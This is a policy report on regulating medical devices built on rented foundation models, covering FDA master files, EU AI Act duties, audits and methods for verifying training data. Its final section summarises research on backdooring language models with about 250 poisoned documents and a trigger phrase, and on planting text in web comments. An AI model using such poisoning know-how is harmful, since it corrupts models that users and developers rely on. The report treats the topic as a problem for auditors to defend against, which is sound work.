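Device makers have long used software they did not write, such as operating systems and programs that open image files. IEC 62304, the main international standard for device software, calls these components "software of unknown provenance". The term covers generally available software that was not developed for use in a medical device, as well as older software without adequate development records. A rented language model fits the first description, however good its developer's records are.

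The standard allows such components. How much the maker has to do depends on the harm the software could cause, but the main tasks are to:

- record the component's name, manufacturer and exact version;
- specify what the component must do in the device, and what hardware and software it needs;
- check the supplier's published list of known faults;
- work out how a failure could harm a patient, and control that risk;
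- plan for updates and for the end of the supplier's support.

For the riskiest devices, the FDA's guidance on off-the-shelf software also recommends evidence, for example from an audit, that the supplier used suitable development methods. A small device firm is unlikely to get permission to audit a frontier developer.

These rules work well for a program that opens image files, because the firm can specify the correct output exactly and the same version gives the same result every time. A language model may word its answer differently each time, and no supplier can publish anything close to a complete list of its faults. The standard also has no field for training data, because ordinary software does not learn from examples.

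The standard's most useful requirement here is to control the harm from a failure. The X-ray firm could restrict the model to rewording findings that the radiologist has already confirmed. Ordinary code could then check that the draft mentions every finding and adds none. The firm would still not know what was in the model's training data, but a gap in the model's medical knowledge would matter less.

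### Authorised devices with pre-trained models

Some devices on the American market already contain large pre-trained models. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (software as a medical device) lists two Aidoc products that triage CT scans. The FDA cleared them in January and February 2026, and both public summaries describe a "foundation model-based" system. That phrase identifies the kind of model but not its training data. Apple's summary for its hypertension notification feature is a little more informative. It describes self-supervised learning (training on unlabelled data) on readings from an optical pulse sensor.

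Aidoc and Apple developed their own models, so they could privately answer the FDA's questions about pre-training. Their clearances do not show what reviewers would accept from a firm that builds its product on another firm's model.

UpDoc, which makes software for following up patients between visits, may be a closer precedent. Innolitics describes the version that the FDA cleared in December 2025 as a narrow language model function under a clinician's supervision. Yet a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive this autumn that the agency had not authorised any generative device, and Mesko's count is also zero. The disagreement may be only over what counts as generative. Innolitics says UpDoc's device converses with the patient but follows a fixed protocol. This resembles the X-ray firm's restriction on its rented model.

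The FDA will probably have to decide on less restricted products soon. MedTech Dive reports that the agency has given breakthrough designation to tools from Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners that interpret chest X-rays and write draft reports.

### How master files work for other suppliers

The FDA already has a way to examine a supplier's secrets without passing them to the supplier's customers. A supplier can submit a confidential "device master file" to the agency and let device makers refer to it. For example, a company that sells a coating for catheters may not want catheter makers to know the recipe. It sends the recipe and the results of its safety tests to the FDA, then gives each customer a letter authorising the agency to consult the file. The customer includes the letter in its own application.

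FDA reviewers read the file when an application refers to it, and judge whether the information supports that particular device. They do not approve or reject the file itself. If they find a gap, they can ask the chemical company about it without revealing the recipe to the catheter maker.

Drug regulation works in a similar way. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, gave MedTech Dive the example of a company that makes gel capsules. The company may want to keep its ingredients secret, but the FDA needs to know them to assess a drug that comes in the capsule.

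### A master file for a foundation model

In its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA asked whether the same arrangement could work for foundation models. Innolitics says the agency had already suggested a master file for a model used as a component of someone else's device, in the minutes of their 2024 consultation about a foundation model.

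The process would have four steps:

1. A model developer, or a platform that offers models to other firms, voluntarily submits a confidential file to the FDA.
2. The file's holder authorises a device maker to refer to it.
3. The device maker cites the file in its application, alongside its own evidence about the device.
4. FDA reviewers read both. The public does not see the file, and the device maker need not see it either.

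Hall Render and Innolitics list what the FDA might want in it. The table applies their lists to the report-drafting software.

| Item in the file | What a reviewer could learn |
|---|---|
| Architecture | What kind of model writes the drafts |
| Provenance of the training data | Whether the model learned from medical texts, and whether these included the firm's test reports |
| Supported uses, limitations and failure modes | Whether the developer expects medical use, and which medical errors it has seen |
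| Health benchmarks and results by subgroup | Whether accuracy falls for some groups of patients |
| Guardrails | Which subjects the model avoids or refuses |
| Update commitments | How much warning the firm will get of a new version |
| Availability of audit logs | Whether anyone could reconstruct what the model received and wrote in a disputed case |

The file would not authorise the model for any medical use. The same model can behave very differently in two devices, depending on the instructions, documents and filters each maker adds. The agency therefore wants to evaluate the finished device "and not the foundation model standing alone".

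The list does not specify the level of detail, so "training data provenance" could mean a record of every crawl and licensed archive, or a paragraph about public and private sources. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) mentions model cards as one way for developers to submit the information. If a developer sent in only the card it had already published, reviewers would learn nothing new. A platform that hosts other companies' models may be unable to fill in the provenance item because it did not train them.

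The FDA has not adopted any of this, and it leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to do so. Covington wrote in August that formal policy could be months or years away. The agency has made draft guidance on generative AI a priority for fiscal 2027, but that guidance may not cover master files.

### Updates that the supplier starts

A file describes a model at one point in time, and the supplier may change the model a month later. According to Innolitics, Question 24 of the paper concerns updates made by the model developer instead of the device maker. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the range of responses the FDA is considering, from having the device maker only record the change in its quality management system to requiring it to get the FDA's authorisation first. A change control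 plan could cover updates the device maker can foresee.

Prior authorisation is possible only if the firm can keep using the old version while it waits. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) application within 90 days, not counting the time the applicant takes to answer questions. If the supplier switched off the old version 60 days after announcing the new one, the firm might have to withdraw its product until the FDA decided. The firm therefore needs a contract that fixes the version, guarantees notice of changes and keeps the old version running long enough for the FDA to decide. Hall Render also advises firms to review their audit rights and how they would respond to incidents and service failures.

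The firm can test for changes that nobody has announced. In 2024 Innolitics asked the FDA whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough to catch a cloud supplier changing its model unexpectedly. Such a test should quickly reveal a new output format or a large loss of accuracy, but it can miss rare errors. Suppose an update introduces a serious error into 1 in 500 drafts. The chance that 200 randomly chosen test cases include no example of it is:

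(1 − 1/500)^200 ≈ 0.67

The firm would need about 1,500 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Repeating the same 200 cases every night would not help much, because it would mostly retest the same situations.

A firm that downloads an open model avoids this problem, since its copy stays the same until the firm changes it. If the developer has also published the training data, as with Olmo 3, the firm can name the pre-training dataset too. However, the firm may have to accept a less capable model.

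### What the comments asked for

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments offering competing advice. Much of the disagreement is about who should be responsible for a device's safety and when they should have to demonstrate it.

Groups representing hospitals and doctors want technology companies to be responsible for generative AI medical devices, arguing that a tool's makers are best equipped to evaluate it (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This is reasonable when one company trains the model and sells the finished device. But when an X-ray firm builds on a frontier developer's model, the firm knows the patients and the developer knows the training data, so neither is well equipped to evaluate everything. The main US doctors' association, the AMA, has called for oversight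 proportionate to risk.

The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the maker monitored it more closely afterwards. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to the companies that would benefit, strongly favours this because monitoring can catch failures that no earlier study would have predicted. The Coalition for Health AI urged the FDA to strengthen monitoring but also keep rigorous review before sale, according to Targeted News Service. Closer monitoring makes sense for devices that depend on another firm's model, however strict the review before sale, because the supplier may replace the version that reviewers examined.

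The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) drew on feedback from device manufacturers, health systems and foundation model providers. It supports a risk-based framework but does not want it to become a new device classification system. It also objects to broad claims about a device's "competency" and prefers tests of the specific tasks the device is meant to perform. A device maker can run such tests without knowing the pre-training data, so the approach is practical for firms that rent a model. But the tests cover only the situations the maker thinks to include, and knowing the training data could help it choose them.

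Not all device makers are waiting for new rules. Aidoc's chief executive told MedTech Dive that guidance on generative AI would be helpful but not critical, while UpDoc's chief executive praised the discussion paper and called for the FDA to lead. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that, in an earlier round of comments, the industry group AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing powers were sufficient, and the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to market.

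Patients' representatives have tended to ask for more oversight. When the FDA consulted separately on monitoring AI devices, patients wanted stronger reporting after sale and device companies opposed new requirements, according to MedTech Dive. Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, also wants more oversight of general chatbots, even those not marketed for health. A master file would not provide that oversight, because reviewers would consult it only when a device maker cited it.

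### What EU law requires suppliers to share

Article 53(1)(b) of the EU AI Act already requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give information about it to the firms that build on it. The information must be enough for those firms to meet their own duties under the Act, and Annex XII lists the minimum contents. These include the tasks the developer intends the model to perform, its acceptable-use policy, its architecture and number of parameters, and the technical means of building it into a product. The developer must also describe the type and provenance of the training data and how it curated the data.

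| | Foundation model master file (FDA's idea) | Annex XII information (EU law) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on the developer | None; filing would be voluntary | Compulsory, except for free and open-source models without systemic risk |
| Main reader | FDA reviewers | Firms that build on the model |
| Training data | Provenance | Type, provenance and curation |
| Results by subgroup | Included | Not listed |
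| Failures and limits | Known limitations and medical failure modes | Enough for a good understanding of the model's limits |
| Updates | Commitments to notify device makers | Documentation kept up to date; no set period of notice |
| Audit logs | Whether they are available | Not listed |

The EU's approach is stronger in one important respect, because the X-ray firm has a legal right to the information and can use it to plan its own tests. If the firm learned that the model was trained on few reports about children, it could test it on more children's cases or exclude children from the intended use. With a confidential master file, FDA reviewers might know of this weakness while the firm did not.

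But Annex XII does not specify how much detail the developer must give. The form in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lets developers state where their data came from by ticking categories such as web crawling, user data and private datasets. Those categories would not give the FDA the name of the pre-training dataset, which it requests. Annex XI requires more detail, including how the developer obtained and selected the data and how it looked for unsuitable sources and biases, but this goes in a file for the AI Office that the downstream firm has no right to see.

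Once the high-risk duties apply to device makers in August 2028, Article 25(4) will also require the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of a component to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply with the Act. This requirement could give the X-ray firm a basis for demanding test results by language, or notice of updates. But both articles protect the supplier's trade secrets, so it can still argue about what it has to reveal.

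### Trade secrets and the supplier's incentives

Confidential filing would largely address developers' common objection that a detailed account of their training data would help competitors copy their models. Competitors and customers would not see the file, and federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authorisation. Suppliers of coatings and capsules have accepted this arrangement for recipes that are central to their businesses. A developer could reasonably worry about a leak, but it would face a similar risk in giving its technical documentation to the AI Office.

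Confidential filing does not address the fear of lawsuits, which Orr considers one reason developers are secretive. If a developer told the FDA that it had trained its model on pirated textbooks, a court could still order the developer to give its own copy of the file to publishers suing it. The publishers might have to keep the document confidential, but they could use it in the case. A developer worried about this would prefer to write as little as possible, even in a confidential filing.

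Confidentiality also doesn't give developers a positive reason to take part. Innolitics reports that in Question 25 the FDA acknowledges developers' "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. A catheter-coating company depends on catheter makers, so it loses sales if the FDA cannot assess its coating. But a frontier developer sells to almost every industry, so losing a few device makers would do it little harm.

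Developers would have more reason to file if it cost them less. The FDA could accept the technical documentation they already keep for the AI Office, with a medical supplement. One file could then support applications from many device makers, so the developer wouldn't have to answer each of them separately. Innolitics thinks a file could also help a developer stand out from competitors. This seems most plausible for a company that already sells to hospitals or whose rivals have filed.

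For a device whose errors could seriously injure patients, the FDA could also expect the maker to use either a model with an adequate master file or an open model with published data and a fixed version. Developers that wanted this business would then have to file. For a low-risk device, the agency could accept strict limits on what the model does and good tests of the finished product. But leading developers might decline to file, and makers of high-risk devices would then have to use weaker models, possibly with worse results for patients. The FDA could reduce this danger by first asking for the information that device makers need most and developers can provide most easily, such as version numbers, notice of updates and known medical failures.

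The agency could also divide the file in two, as European drug regulators do for the active ingredients of medicines. The ingredient's manufacturer shares an open part with its customer and sends a restricted part only to the authorities. It must tell both the customer and the authorities before it changes the file. A model developer could put the exact mix of its data and how it selected them in the restricted part. The open part would list the languages and medical subjects that the data cover, when the data were collected, known weaknesses and the terms for updates. The X-ray firm could then choose its tests knowing something about the model it was renting, and the developer would not have to give its customers the details most useful to a competitor.

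## Auditing the records

A developer could complete every field in its training data documentation and still get some entries wrong or leave out an awkward source. Device regulators, who face the same problem, read a manufacturer's documents before a device goes on sale and may later visit the firm to compare them with what its staff did. EU law does not provide for routine visits to developers of general-purpose models. Checks on their records depend on what the AI Office requests and on technical tests that are still mostly experimental.

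### How the FDA inspects a device maker

An FDA reviewer assessing a 510(k) application normally works from the maker's written account. Only applications for premarket approval routinely lead to an inspection before the agency decides, and very few AI-enabled devices take that route. However, a recent 510(k) clearance can raise a maker's priority for a later inspection, according to the FDA's *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026), the manual its investigators follow.

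Investigators examine the maker's quality management system. Since 2 February 2026 this system has had to follow ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers. The FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) explains that the agency adopted the standard to align its rules with those of other countries. ISO 13485 dates from 2016 and has no clause on training data, so investigators must apply its general clauses on design, purchasing, changes and records.

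Inspectors divide a firm's quality system into six areas, such as change control, design, and outsourcing. On a routine visit to a firm with an acceptable history, they examine at least one topic in each area. On a first inspection, they work through a longer fixed list that includes software validation. They could therefore complete a routine visit without looking at any dataset records.

Investigators also may formally cite a maker only for inadequate procedures or for failing to follow them, not for a poor design. An investigator could cite the X-ray firm for breaking its own rule that all of a patient's films must stay in one set. But if the firm followed its rules and still trained on too few patients over 85, the investigator could not include that in the list of observations and could only raise it with the agency's reviewers.

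The FDA rarely inspects component suppliers outside the premarket approval programme, and it holds the device maker responsible for controlling them. The FDA Group's *QMSR Is Live, QSIT Is Gone* reports that the agency has ended its policy of not reading internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews. Investigators can now see more of how a maker controls its suppliers, and could read what the X-ray firm wrote after auditing its labelling contractor. The agency can also demand records remotely, before a visit or instead of one.

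A recent case shows why suppliers' data need checking. In February 2024 the FDA warned device makers that some outside laboratories were supplying test data they had fabricated or copied from other submissions. That September it sent warning letters to two Chinese laboratories over failures that cast doubt on their data, and in May 2025 it announced it would reject all study data from both. These laboratories tested physical devices, not AI models. But a maker that bought a copied report might have seen nothing wrong with it, while the FDA could compare it with other makers' reports.

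### How notified bodies check the same records

After issuing a certificate, an EU notified body audits the device maker at least once a year and makes an unannounced visit at least once every five years. Certificates currently expire after five years. Taylor (2026) reported in *Notified bodies propose changes to Commission plan for risk-adaptive device surveillance* that the Commission wants to replace the expiry date with periodic reviews based on risk.

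Notified bodies read only a sample of the files for devices in the middle risk classes. Before issuing a certificate, they have to read at least one representative file from each group or category of devices. MDCG (2025), non-binding joint guidance from the EU's device and AI authorities, confirms that these sampling rules will also apply to AI devices under the AI Act.

For medium-risk laboratory tests, notified bodies are expected to review 15% of the files in each group over five years, though they may reduce this to 5% (MedTech Europe, 2025). In a group of 20 products, that means three files, or one at the reduced rate. The X-ray firm has a single product, so its notified body will read the file. A large maker could have AI products whose data records no outsider reads while a certificate is valid.

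The notified bodies have published the questions they consider good practice. In Team-NB and IG-NB's *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024), the European association of notified bodies and its German counterpart ask, among other things:

- whether the maker keeps its training, validation and test data under version control;
- how long it keeps the data, and what it does if a patient withdraws consent;
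- how it made sure that test data played no part in training;
- whether it can reproduce its test results;
- why any pre-trained model it used suits the task.

The questionnaire links many of its questions to a clause of ISO 13485, so a maker can tell which of its existing procedures should contain the answer. The notified bodies cite no standard for five of the eight questions about labelling, so an auditor who finds the labelling instructions too vague has to rely more on professional judgement. Team-NB (2026) still listed the questionnaire as active on 30 June, but it is voluntary and does not cover the AI Act's specific requirements.

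From August 2028, notified bodies will have much stronger powers over data. MDCG explains that they will have to apply parts of the AI Act's Annex VII when they assess a high-risk device. These provisions require the maker to give the notified body full access to the training, validation and test data, remotely if appropriate. The notified body can demand further tests and must run its own if the maker's are unsatisfactory. As a last resort, it can ask for the trained model and its parameters. If the training data do not meet the Act's requirements, the maker must retrain the model before applying again.

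Notified bodies may also need independent datasets for extra tests, according to Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). More immediately, each body might need a new designation under the AI Act. In a statement on the Omnibus, Team-NB estimated that the designation procedures might not start until early 2027, which would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess the devices. Team-NB has an interest in a later deadline, but the bodies do have to be designated before they can assess devices.

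### One dataset from plan to test

Suppose the X-ray firm, whose retrained model failed for patients over 85, buys 6,000 more films of patients in that age group from a hospital network. Each step should leave a record that an auditor can compare with the next step's record.

| Record | The firm's entry | What an auditor could check | ISO 13485 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design plan | Why the firm needs the films, which patients qualify and who approves the data | Whether the plan is older than the purchase | 7.3.2, 7.3.3 |
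| Purchase record | Evaluation of the supplier, the contract, and a delivery of 6,000 films, of which the firm rejected 60 | Whether the films match the contract, and why the firm rejected the 60 | 7.4 |
| Version log | Version 5: 40,000 old films + 5,940 new ones − 12 after patients withdrew consent = 45,928 | Whether the stored files match this count and their checksums | 4.2.5, 7.3.9 |
| Test report | The model trained on version 5, and its results on films from other hospitals | Whether any test patient appears in version 5, and whether a second run gives the same results | 7.3.6, 7.3.7 |

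The auditor could pick 30 films from version 5 and trace each one back to a delivery and a contract. This would expose films that the firm had no right to use. The auditor could also pick 30 films from the delivery and trace them forward to version 5. Only this forward check would reveal whether staff had quietly dropped the films that the model performed poorly on.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that the US quality rule requires new verification when a maker changes a device's design, but that a generative device may change continuously or lose accuracy without any distinct modification. In that case, an auditor who looked only at change records would find nothing to sample.

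### What 300 random records can reveal

Until February 2026, the FDA used a guide that gave investigators statistical tables for choosing how many records to read. They could use a table with 99% confidence for life-supporting devices and one with 95% confidence for lower-risk devices. They drew records at random where possible, and could read all of them if there were about 30 or fewer. Investigators now choose records according to the product's risks and their own experience.

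An experienced investigator may find more faults this way than a random draw would. But only a random sample supports a numerical statement about the records that nobody read. If a share p of the records is faulty, the chance that n random records include at least one faulty one is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With 1% of records faulty and 300 drawn, this is 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95.

| Share of records that are faulty | Chance that 300 records include one | Records needed for a 95% chance |
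|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03% | About 3 million |

These figures hardly depend on the size of the collection. A sample of 300 is as informative about the 2.14 billion pages in Common Crawl's August snapshot as it is about the firm's 45,928 films. The size of a web crawl is therefore no reason to exempt it from this kind of audit.

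A dataset can contain many faulty records even if an audit sample contains none. If the auditor finds nothing wrong in 300 films, up to about 1% of version 5, or 459 films, could still be faulty. In the web snapshot, 1% would be 21 million pages.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every fault. If the auditor noticed only four out of five faults, the chance of finding at least one at a 1% fault rate would fall from 95% to 91%. A forged consent form that looks genuine would pass however many records the auditor read.

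### Missing sources and rare documents

Even a perfect random sample comes from a list that the developer supplied. If the developer left a pirated book collection off the list, the auditor cannot draw a page from it, whether the sample is 300 pages or 3 million.

To find missing sources, an auditor has to start from records that the developer kept for other reasons, such as payments to data suppliers, crawler logs and storage bills. The amount of computation provides another check. Suppose a developer reports that it trained a model with 200 billion parameters using 3 × 10^25 operations, and lists 20 trillion tokens of data. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter and token, the model processed:

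3 × 10^25 / (6 × 2 × 10^11) = 2.5 × 10^13 tokens

The estimate is 25 trillion tokens, 5 trillion more than the list contains. The developer may have an innocent explanation, such as using some of the data twice, but the auditor knows to ask about the difference. This check can find only large omissions. A hidden collection of 10 billion tokens would be 0.04% of the total, well within the error of the estimate.

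Random samples also miss documents that are on the list but very rare. Suppose 500 pages in the August snapshot contain usable instructions for making a nerve agent. A sample of 300 pages would have about a 0.007% chance of including one of them. People would have to read about 12.8 million pages for a 95% chance of seeing one, which would take one person about 18 years of work at ten seconds a page.

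Checking a sample suits the X-ray firm's risk fairly well, because a handful of bad films among 45,928 would probably do little damage. But a few hundred bad documents could matter a great deal to a general-purpose model, particularly if someone planted them. An auditor concerned about such documents should test whether the developer's search software finds examples the auditor has inserted, as in the search for copied test questions.

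### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office's main source of information about a model is the technical documentation that Article 53 of the AI Act requires. Besides the account of selection and bias mentioned earlier, Annex XI requires the developer to record the type and provenance of its training, test and validation data, the number of data points, their scope and main characteristics, and how it cleaned and filtered them. Annex XI does not specify how detailed these records must be, so a developer might describe its cleaning only as "web pages, filtered for quality".

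Developers that signed the EU's code of practice have also promised to control this documentation for quality and integrity, protect it from unintended alteration and keep old versions for ten years after the model's release. These promises resemble parts of a device maker's quality system, but no outside body conducts scheduled audits to check that developers keep them.

The Omnibus did not delay the office's enforcement powers, as the law firm Cooley notes. Acting for the Commission, the office can now take several steps:

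- **Request information.** Under Article 91, it can demand the technical documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance.
- **Evaluate the model.** Under Article 92, it can test a model if the information is insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including source code.
- **Order changes.** Under Article 93, it can require the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
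- **Propose a fine.** Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer for breaking the rules, refusing access, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The limit described earlier applies.

The kinds of access listed in Article 92 do not include access to training data. The office could argue under Article 91 that it needs samples of the data, or the logs of a training run, to check whether the documentation is accurate. A developer could reply that it only has to provide information about its data, not the data themselves. The law is much clearer about medical devices.

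| | Notified body and a high-risk device, from August 2028 | AI Office and a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| When it checks | Before sale, then at regular audits | When it decides to, usually after release |
| Access to training data | Full access to the datasets | Information about the data; no express right to the datasets |
| Access to the model | Parameters, as a last resort | Access for an evaluation, including source code |
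| If the data are poor | The maker must retrain before applying again | No general quality standard for the data |

The only steps the office is known to have taken so far are requests for information, which it began sending in August. These requests can reveal that a document is missing or contradicts itself, but they cannot establish that a consistent document is true, because the developer supplies the answers.

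### Testing a claim about training data

Researchers have looked for ways to check such claims without relying on the developer's word. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, proposes that a developer give a verifier a transcript of the training run, containing the data in the order the model saw them, the training code, and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The verifier would then test whether this transcript could have produced the finished model.

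Signed data logs make it hard to alter the transcript later. Before training, the developer computes a checksum for every document, combines the checksums into one short code, signs the code and files it with the regulator, which would not need to hold the data itself. Changing a single word in any document would change the code. A standard method of combining the checksums would also let the developer prove later that a particular page was among the 2.14 billion in the August snapshot by supplying only 31 other checksums.

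A log shows that the list of training data has not changed since the developer filed it, but not that the list was complete or that the developer trained the model on the data listed.

**Re-running part of the training** addresses that second gap. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, trains the earlier one on the logged data and checks whether the result matches the later one. Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches between checkpoints and the verifier repeats 20, using about 2% of the original compute. If the developer lied about the data in 50 stretches, the verifier has a 64% chance of picking at least one of them. If it lied about only one, the chance is 2%, so this method, like reading random records, is likely to miss rare events.

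The match is also rarely exact, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, and the small differences grow during training. A verifier has to tolerate some mismatch, which a dishonest developer might exploit. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), Fang, Jia and colleagues describe ways to forge the evidence for an earlier scheme using little computation. Choi and colleagues made forgery harder by having the developer commit in advance to the random numbers that determine the model's starting point and the order of its data.

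Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, largely removed the rounding problem for small models. The developer trains at higher precision than it needs, rounds the results and records the rounding decisions that could differ on another chip. Srivastava and colleagues used this record to reproduce training exactly on three types of Nvidia chip, including for the language model GPT-2. But repeating even 2% of a frontier run would take a large cluster and access to all the data used in that 2%.

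Cryptographic proofs could in principle let a verifier check how a model was trained without repeating the computation or seeing the data. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports that proving a single training step took about 15 minutes for an image model with 10 million parameters. A model with 200 billion parameters is 20,000 times larger, and training it takes many steps.

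Membership tests use the finished model to check whether a given document was in its training data. A model usually predicts text it was trained on slightly better than similar new text, so a tester measures how well it predicts the document. Choi and colleagues applied a version of this idea to checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, because a model fits the examples it has just seen especially closely. If a checkpoint predicts the documents logged just before it no better than expected, the developer probably did not use them. A few documents missing from the log would barely affect such a test.

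Without checkpoints, the signal is much weaker. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues tested models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that most attempts to identify training documents barely beat guessing. The models had seen most documents only about once, and new web text often resembles old web text. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tried a method that takes far more compute because it involves training many comparison models. In realistic settings, it still scored an AUC below 0.7 (guessing scores 0.5).

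Tests on whole collections do better because they combine many weak signals. In *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), Maini, Jia and colleagues correctly identified which parts of a public collection a model had learned from, with no false alarms. Their method needs comparison text that is of the same kind and that the developer certainly did not use. A novelist might have unpublished drafts, but a regulator checking a web crawl would struggle to find such text.

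Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that, for ordinary text, nobody can properly calculate how often a test would wrongly conclude that a model was trained on a document. That would require knowing how the same model would have behaved without the document. One remedy they propose is to plant random text in advance. A publisher could generate 1,000 random strings, pick one at random and put it on its website. If the model later assigns that string the highest probability of the 1,000, the chance of this happening without training on the string is 1 in 1,000. A negative result proves little, though, because the developer's filters may delete the string and the model may not memorise something it sees only a few times.

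The most informative of these methods depend on checkpoints and logs that a developer must save during training. A regulator that asked for them only after a dispute began might find them gone, or be unable to tell whether the developer had created them afterwards. A duty to keep them would have to apply before training starts.

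## Whether such records would make frontier models safer

Nobody has directly tested whether better records of training data make medical devices safer. The closest evidence comes from recalls, in which a maker corrects a faulty product or takes it off the market. Two studies have examined whether makers recall AI-enabled devices more often when no clinical testing has been reported.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

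*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database. Makers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some several times, for a total of 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. After adjustment for specialty, year and type of company, devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7).

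Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar pattern in the raw figures for 903 devices.

| Group of devices | Devices | Recalled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |
| Software only | 664 | 14 | 2.1% |
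| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 | 12.1% |

The gap shrank once Ren and colleagues allowed for other differences between the devices. For a typical radiology device with hardware and no reported safety problems, they estimated a 3.7% chance of a recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. The intervals around the two estimates overlap almost completely. Their statistical method pulls weak effects towards zero, so the true gap may be larger. Hardware had a much clearer effect, and a recall over an overheating scanner part is unrelated to training data.

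Neither study measured how well makers documented their data. A firm that pays for a clinical study may also have better engineers, and a study missing from the public record may exist in a confidential file. Recalls are a poor measure of harm, because a firm that tracks complaints carefully may recall a product for a fault that a careless competitor never notices. In Lee and colleagues' data, publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may have pressed these companies to launch quickly, but the companies may also have more devices in use and more staff looking for faults.

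Ren and colleagues also recorded whether each device had a study from the phase in which its maker designed and trained the model, which comes closer to documentation. Makers recalled one of the 91 devices with such a study (1.1%) and 42 of the 812 without one (5.2%). At the higher rate, about five of the 91 would have had a recall, a difference of only about four devices. Ren and colleagues do not list having such a study among the factors associated with recalls after adjustment.

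The recall studies therefore support clinical testing more than record-keeping. The case for records is indirect. A reviewer needs them to judge whether a test was fair, as the EEG studies with data leakage showed.

### Clearance by comparison with older devices

Critics blame the thin evidence partly on the 510(k) route, in which each maker compares its product with an older one. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* argues that gaps in evidence can pass down a chain of devices, because the older product may never have had rigorous testing either. Only three of the 1,357 devices had a registered trial that measured outcomes such as deaths, serious illness or patients' ability to function. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found reports of clinical performance studies for about half of the devices it examined,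 and few of those studies were randomised trials.

Congress created the route in 1976, and since 1997 the law has required the FDA to ask for the least burdensome evidence that will settle the question. The rationale is that a small improvement to a familiar device carries mostly familiar risks, so a full trial would be expensive and reveal little. When the Institute of Medicine, an adviser to the US government, recommended replacing the route in 2011, the FDA replied that the route should not be eliminated. The critics accept that missing public evidence does not prove weak oversight, since the FDA also monitors devices in ways the public cannot see.

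The reasoning holds for a second program that flags pneumonia on X-rays. It is much weaker for a new frontier model, which usually has abilities its predecessor lacked. If regulators of frontier models copied both the FDA's forms and its usual standard of proof, developers could submit complete files that contain little evidence of safety.

### Poisoned data

Poisoning means planting text in a model's training data to change its behaviour. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested it by training models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The planted documents created a backdoor, so the models behaved normally until a prompt contained a trigger phrase, which made them produce gibberish. At every size, 250 planted documents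 were enough, but 100 were not. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training data.

A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it survives later safety training. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that text planted in public comments on web pages can get through the filters developers use. Such text shifted their models' preferences between pairs of companies, but later training to follow instructions removed most of the effect in the larger models. This offers some reassurance, but even those models had at most 1.3 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for frontier models.

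A list of domains would not reveal 250 planted documents on ordinary websites, and a random sample would almost certainly miss them. A record for each page would be more useful. Graf and colleagues suggest separating visitors' comments from the main text, flagging pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page from different dates. Common Crawl already records each page's address and when it was fetched, so a developer would mainly have to add who could write on the page.

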